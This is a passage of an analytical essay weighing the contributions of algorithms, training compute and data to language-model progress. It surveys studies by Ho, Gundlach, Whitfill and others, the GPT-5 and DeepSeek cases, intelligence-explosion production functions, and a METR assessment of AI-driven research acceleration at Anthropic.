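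These rates probably still overstate progress in methods, because developers increasingly train models with popular tests in mind and many recent models reason at length before answering. Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, which came seven and a half months after its predecessor, did better with about a tenth of the training compute. But it wrote so much more for each answer that it cost more to run, so the extra compute needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

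### Did compute explain 80 to 90% of progress at the frontier?

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attributed much more of the progress to compute. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, and techniques particular to one developer.

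They attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Their main comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The table measures improvement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
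| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Techniques particular to the developer | +0.3 |
| Everything particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

More compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its estimated compute would predict. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP comes from an outside website. It is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution from compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose figures came from that website, and compute was still the main factor.

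The starting point matters even more, because Llama 2 was not the best model of its time. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and used about 26 times as much training compute. In the comparison that starts with Llama 2, compute grows about 5,000-fold in less than two years, compared with about 13-fold at the usual rate of fivefold a year. The comparison therefore exaggerates the growth in compute used for leading models.

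The estimate for methods is less unusual. Mertens and his co-authors found that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of their data, or roughly 3.5 times a year. This is a little faster than Ho's team had found for earlier models. The two studies' results on the importance of algorithms differ mostly because their assumptions about compute growth are very different.

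Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. Nearly half came from factors specific to individual models. Developers also differed in efficiency, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer did. Microsoft concentrated on small models trained on carefully chosen and artificial text, so its advantage may come more from its data than from its algorithms.

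Among the main developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining the rest, and Minitron's compute figure matches the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used, so including it removes most of the apparent 50-fold reduction.

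### Why the estimates differ so much

In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho found that the uncertainty ranges of published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The table shows the main results as how much the compute needed for the same performance falls each year.

| Source | Models | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
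| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, about 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 combined tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times, shared progress only | – |

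Some of the spread in the estimates is real, because they cover different skills and periods. Much of the rest comes from poor data. Many of the compute figures are estimates by outsiders, and one wrong guess can change the slope of a line drawn through a few models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that rate would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

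Tests that quickly become too easy add to the problem, because they leave researchers with few models to compare over a long period. Combining tests helps, but it assumes one number can describe a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better at programming and worse with images than their overall scores predicted.

The estimates also don't fully account for methods that developers use after the main stage of training, such as reinforcement learning. Ho's 2024 study left these methods out. Later studies include some of their benefits, but there is little public data on how much compute the methods use. If a study counts the better scores but not the additional compute, it overstates the improvement from algorithms. Individual techniques have typically improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, although developers can't expect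 a new one every year.

Another problem is that the 2024 formula treats every laboratory's methods as equally good in any given year, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If laboratories with better methods also use more compute, the formula attributes part of the benefit of their methods to compute, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But laboratories with better methods might instead use less compute, because they can produce a leading model with less, and then the estimate is too high.

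Whitfill ran simulations with a true improvement rate of 45% a year. The formula gave only 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with larger training datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). He does not know which case is more common.

He did find a hint that Ho's 2024 estimate was too high. The exponent for training data, b, was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho's fit. The calculation divides by b, so Ho's estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. A threefold improvement a year would become about 13%. Ho called the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

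The problem is probably less serious than that. Ho's preferred formula leaves out E, the loss that no model can remove, so its exponents describe the whole loss and are small, as Kaplan's were for the same reason. Leaving out E should also make the measured improvement over time smaller, so much of the error may cancel when that improvement is divided by the exponent. Ho's team found that including E made little difference to the result, and Whitfill described the ninefold figure as a first pass. His general point still applies to nearly every estimate based on published models.

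Ho's best guess, including all stages of training, is an improvement of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One reason to believe in an improvement of severalfold a year is that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, did much better on MMLU than GPT-3 with about the same training compute. Ho calculates that this implies a twofold to fivefold improvement a year. The agreement between the statistical studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same compute estimates from Epoch AI.

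### Turning a rate into a share

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of g, the methods' share of growth in effective compute is

ln g / (ln g + ln 5).

| Yearly improvement from methods (g) | Share from methods | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 6% | 94% |
| 2 times | 30% | 70% |
| 3 times | 41% | 59% |
| 6 times | 53% | 47% |
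| 10 times | 59% | 41% |
| 50 times | 71% | 29% |
| 300 times | 78% | 22% |

Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year therefore puts the share of progress from algorithms between 30% and 71%. His central guess puts it slightly above half, while the older estimate of threefold a year puts it at about two-fifths. The evidence doesn't settle whether algorithms or computing power contributed more, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that either contributed almost nothing.

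Catch-up rates don't belong in this formula because they describe how quickly smaller models match older ones, while the fivefold growth in compute describes the largest training runs. Combining a catch-up rate of 60 times a year with that growth would give methods 72% of the credit for progress they may not have produced.

The share credited to algorithms also depends on how much companies spend on compute. The same tenfold improvement in algorithms over a year would get 59% of the credit if training compute grew fivefold, but 77% if it only doubled. Ho's team found that the share for algorithms fell in the years before 2023, which may simply mean that budgets grew faster.

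A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes methods and compute contribute separately. Suppose an old method on an old computer solves 10 out of 100 problems. A faster computer or a better method alone raises this to 20, but together they raise it to 70. Whichever improvement is counted first gets credit for 10 of the 60 additional problems, and the other gets credit for 50. A Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each improvement 30. This divides the credit fairly, but 40 of the 60 problems needed both improvements.

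Leela Chess Zero judges positions with a neural network, and programs of this kind can beat conventional ones on modern hardware. But in Hippke's tests on a slow processor from the 1990s, Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8, a conventional program, to reach 3,000 points. In a swap experiment on that processor, the neural network would therefore have looked worse than the older method. Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the largest algorithmic gains in language models also grow with the compute used.

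The two are also hard to separate in historical data, because developers usually introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time. Growth in compute may also cause some of the improvement in methods, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two co-authors, assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress more than researchers' labour does. On that assumption, slower growth in compute would also slow the improvement in methods. If methods improved threefold a year, the formula would still attribute 41% of past growth to them, but much of that 41% would not have happened without growth in compute.

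## Do algorithmic gains depend on growing compute?

Dividing the credit between methods and compute only makes sense if the methods would have helped about as much without the growth in compute. Supporters of the third view doubt that they would have, because they think many of the best gains depend on scale and that researchers often need large training runs to find them.

### Removing one invention at a time

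The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

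| Modern component | What it does | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to move each weight | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network how far apart two words are | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU units | Let one signal control how much of another gets through | 1.17 times |
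| Cosine schedule | Makes the adjustments smaller as training proceeds | Under 1.05 times |

None of these inventions halves the compute needed, and their combined effect is smaller than their separate effects suggest. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed a 1.33-fold gain. An old part may work badly in a modern network even if it worked well alongside other old parts, so putting back one old part at a time exaggerates the value of the newer part.

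The whole change from an LSTM, the older recurrent design, to a modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in these small networks. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for three other improvements from the literature: a factor of about 3 for better data, about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token. Multiplied together, the four factors come to 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

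### Why a gain can grow with compute

The team then trained models of many sizes, with LSTMs of up to about 20 million weights and transformers of up to about 29 million. They compared the compute needed to lower the reducible loss, which is the loss above the minimum that even an ideal predictor would have. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

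This is what one would expect if the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the reducible loss is k₁ × C^(−a) for the old method and k₂ × C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with a smaller amount c:

k₁ × C^(−a) = k₂ × c^(−b), so c = (k₂/k₁)^(1/b) × C^(a/b).

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

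C / c = (k₁/k₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the new method saves the same factor at every scale. If b is larger than a, that factor grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a = 0.067 for LSTMs and b = 0.093 for modern transformers, which makes the exponent 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. An LSTM would need 24 times as much compute to get the same improvement that a transformer gets from ten times as much.

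A transformer with four components reverted to their early versions had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The later versions of those components therefore reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale. Most of the advantage that grows with compute came from the original transformer.

Hoffmann's team corrected Kaplan's advice on how to balance the number of weights against the amount of training text. This correction also matters more in larger runs, because Kaplan's advice was nearly right for small runs but became less accurate as runs grew. Gundlach's team gives a formula for how much a developer who had followed Kaplan's advice exactly would gain by switching to the corrected balance.

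| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correct balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 10²³ | 7 times |
| 10²⁵ | 46 times |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a researcher who tried the new balance would have seen no benefit.

### Extending the lines to 2023

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023.

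| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Correct balance of weights and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All of them | 3,360 times | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's team estimated, and better data might explain some of the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over roughly a decade. Chips that double in performance every two years improve 32-fold in ten years, so algorithms may have progressed more slowly than hardware at this small scale.

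The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the lines still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Even the 29-fold gain seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted line for LSTMs does not reach that loss until about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

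The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but few have looked for the best settings for large LSTMs. Better settings could reduce the gap or change how it varies with scale. The finding that the gap widens with scale is more reliable than the figure of 352. At the scale of 2017 models, a much shorter extrapolation gives a gain of about 77, fairly close to the 60 that Ho's team attributed to the transformer at that scale.

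If the finding is right, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invented nothing new and trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs grows with compute, but it would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A study that measures progress against old models can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years without new algorithms.

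Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to estimate how much algorithms would have improved without the growth in compute. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute, but would have risen 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every thirteen months instead of about every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

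### A separate test with two sizes of network

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results its inventors published in 2017. The best earlier systems used 23 times as much compute as the smaller transformer in one comparison, and about 52 times as much as the larger one in another. These comparisons need no extrapolation, but they cover only one task and a narrow range of compute.

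They also trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights to see how the value of an invention changed with model size. In the table, a score above 1 means the invention saved compute, and a score below 1 means it used more.

| Invention | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word looks back at only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention mechanism share stored values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
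| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues classified the two attention methods as compute-dependent because they did badly in the smaller network and made little difference in the larger one. Neither method saved training compute at either size, so the experiment shows only that their disadvantage shrank in the larger network. Multi-query attention is also a poor test, since its main purpose is to reduce the resources needed to run trained models.

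The combined gain from the "compute-independent" methods fell by almost half when the network roughly doubled in size, so these methods seem to depend on scale too, but in the opposite direction. The experiment tested only two sizes, with a fixed number of training steps, which is not enough to establish a trend for either group of methods. But it does illustrate why small tests can mislead, since a researcher with only the smaller network would have rejected sparse attention and overestimated the benefit of rotary encoding.

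### Why discovery may need large experiments

Developers report the same problem at much larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory therefore has to pay for large tests to find out which ideas to keep.

Some algorithmic ideas would have been nearly useless on earlier models. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers would probably have achieved little with GPT-2, and reasoning training would have done little for GPT-3.

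Larger machines can also make a good idea easier to notice. An inventor has to tune both the old and new methods carefully to be sure of a 3% improvement, but a hundredfold improvement is obvious even in a clumsy version. Forethought argues that once computers were large enough, even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin, so somebody would have found it before long.

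This argument resembles Moravec's account of how faster computers led to better methods, but researchers can miss a good method even when they have enough compute. Residual connections, for example, would have worked on computers ten years older than the ones they were first used on. The third view is better supported for language models since 2017 than for AI as a whole.

### Did better data do most of the work?

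A rival explanation is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from better training data. Beren Millidge argued for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and use existing models to generate large amounts of text about mathematics, programming and other skills that people test.

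Millidge's main example of the effect of better data is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model took about 18 times as much compute to train as a Llama 2 model of the same size. The example therefore doesn't separate the effect of better data from the effect of more data and compute. Millidge described his case as based on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data.

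Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared models trained on different text by their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

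If those gains were fully independent, together they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 44. But Patel and Han found that the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. They still concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding a fixed bonus for each recipe and each data collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, that test used exam points, and gains that add up in points don't necessarily multiply when converted into compute.

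The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than model design for small models after 2019, but it is much weaker evidence about the largest ones. A small network benefits a lot from filtering out low-quality text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can learn from mixed text without much harm and may be left with too little text if the filtering is strict. Forethought cites research suggesting that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and eventually disappears. Patel and Han also think the main value of better designs may have been to prevent very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't measure.

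The experiment also starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers that dominates Gundlach's results. Gundlach's team measured how well a model predicts ordinary web text, while Patel and Han measured how well it answers questions. Carefully chosen educational text should help much more with questions. Both studies could therefore be right. The transformer may explain most of the improvement in prediction since 2012, and better data may explain much of the improvement in exam scores since 2019.

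### What a 600-fold fall in cost consists of

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, attributes much of this progress to data, but not all of it. It estimates that improvements to the core method, excluding the transformer itself, have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

The post checks this against nanochat, a small language model that Karpathy released. OpenAI spent about 43,000 dollars on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat matches its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for 73 dollars. That is a fall in cost of about 600 times in seven years. The author suggests this breakdown:

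6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better core methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

The individual factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so the match does not confirm them. But the example shows that several moderate improvements can together cut costs dramatically, without a large breakthrough in algorithms.

The post also gives an example of work that researchers could credit to either compute or algorithms. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, then buys so many more chips that communication between them reduces this to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%. This makes the new cluster 1.5 times as productive, which could count as algorithmic progress. An outsider would see only a larger cluster running at the usual 60%, and would credit the whole gain to compute. Anyone who counts the larger cluster at 60% and then adds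 the engineers' improvement counts that improvement twice.

Better data can hide the use of compute in a similar way, most clearly in distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if one leaves out the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Progress in data depends partly on earlier compute when developers train new models on text written by large models, but not when human experts write the text.

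### GPT-5 and DeepSeek

Cases where a better model used less compute are a useful test, because they should not occur if progress came only from applying the same scale-dependent methods in ever larger runs.

GPT-5 is probably one of them, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5. If so, the company's gains over eighteen months came entirely from work done after the main stage of training, including a large increase in the compute it used for reinforcement learning.

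GPT-5 therefore counts against the claim that every advance needs more total training compute. Part of the improvement must have come from methods or data, and Ho thinks better data explains recent gains of this kind more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Compute still mattered, because OpenAI moved it to a stage where it was more useful and started with a base model that only a large training run could produce.

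DeepSeek is a clearer comparison because it published more details. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1, which did no better. The standard formula for training compute gives almost the same ratio. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama used 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

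Growth in compute can't explain an elevenfold difference between models released five months apart, because DeepSeek used less. Much of the difference probably came from using a mixture of experts, along with better data. But DeepSeek's training run was still about ten times the size of GPT-3's, so it doesn't show that the same methods would have helped as much on a small computer. Forethought points to two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The two estimates conflict, but either would make the constant factor of 2 in Gundlach's reconstruction too low.

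DeepSeek also came close to matching o1 within months of its release, with less training compute. Ho finds this less surprising if methods improve severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of other models. Like other cases of catching up, it doesn't show how little compute DeepSeek would have needed to get there first. DeepSeek's chief executive still thought hardware mattered, saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

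### Could AI researchers make progress without more chips?

The question matters most if AI systems take over AI research. A laboratory could then have the equivalent of millions of researchers, who might improve its methods very quickly without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. It depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

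Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output in terms of inputs. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, both equal to 1 today. A simple function that gives them equal weight is

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, so more labour is useless without more compute, just as more drivers are useless without more taxis. The table shows how much research output grows if AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

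| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| Unlimited | 50 times | 5,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output, however much labour is added. At σ = 0.5, adding labour can at most double output. At σ = 1 or above, there is no limit.

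In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ using data on four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of researchers and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic model gave a σ of about 2.6. In the function above, a hundredfold increase in labour would then produce about 35 times as much research.

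Their other model assumed that experiments are informative only if they are close to the size of a leading training run. As those runs grow, a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments. This model gave an elasticity of about zero, which means that extra labour alone would achieve nothing. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative enough. Evidence that many methods depend on scale favours the lower estimate, although researchers might learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones, as they already do for loss using scaling laws.

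Even without a ceiling, progress accelerates only if ideas don't become too hard to find. Forecasters summarise this with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Epoch AI reports that some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

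Ho thinks two large errors skew these estimates in opposite directions. The first is assuming that methods improve only threefold a year. His best guess is tenfold, which would raise r severalfold. The second is crediting researchers with gains that may have come from running the same methods on larger machines. Correcting this would lower r. He now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still puts the chance of methods improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

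Forethought warns against treating the slower rate at fixed compute as a forecast. If larger machines make new kinds of methods possible, today's machines may already allow some that nobody has explored. A large supply of AI researchers might find many of them even if the supply of chips then stopped growing. This is possible, but an argument that past rates are a poor guide to the future can support almost any forecast.

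The data explanation makes rapid progress on fixed compute somewhat easier to imagine. AI researchers could test different ways of choosing text in small experiments, and could build practice tasks for reinforcement learning without a larger training run. But they can't create more of the internet, and teaching AI to do some jobs may require new records of how people do them. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought concludes that such limits would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it from accelerating.

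### What METR found at Anthropic

The first detailed outside evidence from a leading laboratory came in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed training compute, staffing data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

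According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026, tentatively 80%, to help from AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

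If this is right, methods and data have improved even faster than the headline suggests. Suppose methods and data had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and growth in training compute still supplied as much progress each year as before. Methods and data would then have to improve 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

Employees believed that AI had raised their output by much more than this. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the production function above, 12 times the labour with fixed compute gives 1.8 times the research at σ = 0.5 and 3.5 times at σ = 1. The 2.8-fold increase lies between these, roughly as expected if compute limited research without blocking it. This is only a rough check, because people are poor judges of their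 own productivity and these employees had used that model for only part of the year.

The estimate of 1.9 is also fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that one model, Mythos, was a jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

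Outsiders cannot check the reasoning either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say by how much.

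METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how METR considered the supply of compute. Even the full analysis would not settle the argument about fixed compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Testing whether ideas alone could sustain progress would require observing AI researchers in a laboratory that had stopped adding chips, and no leading developer has stopped.
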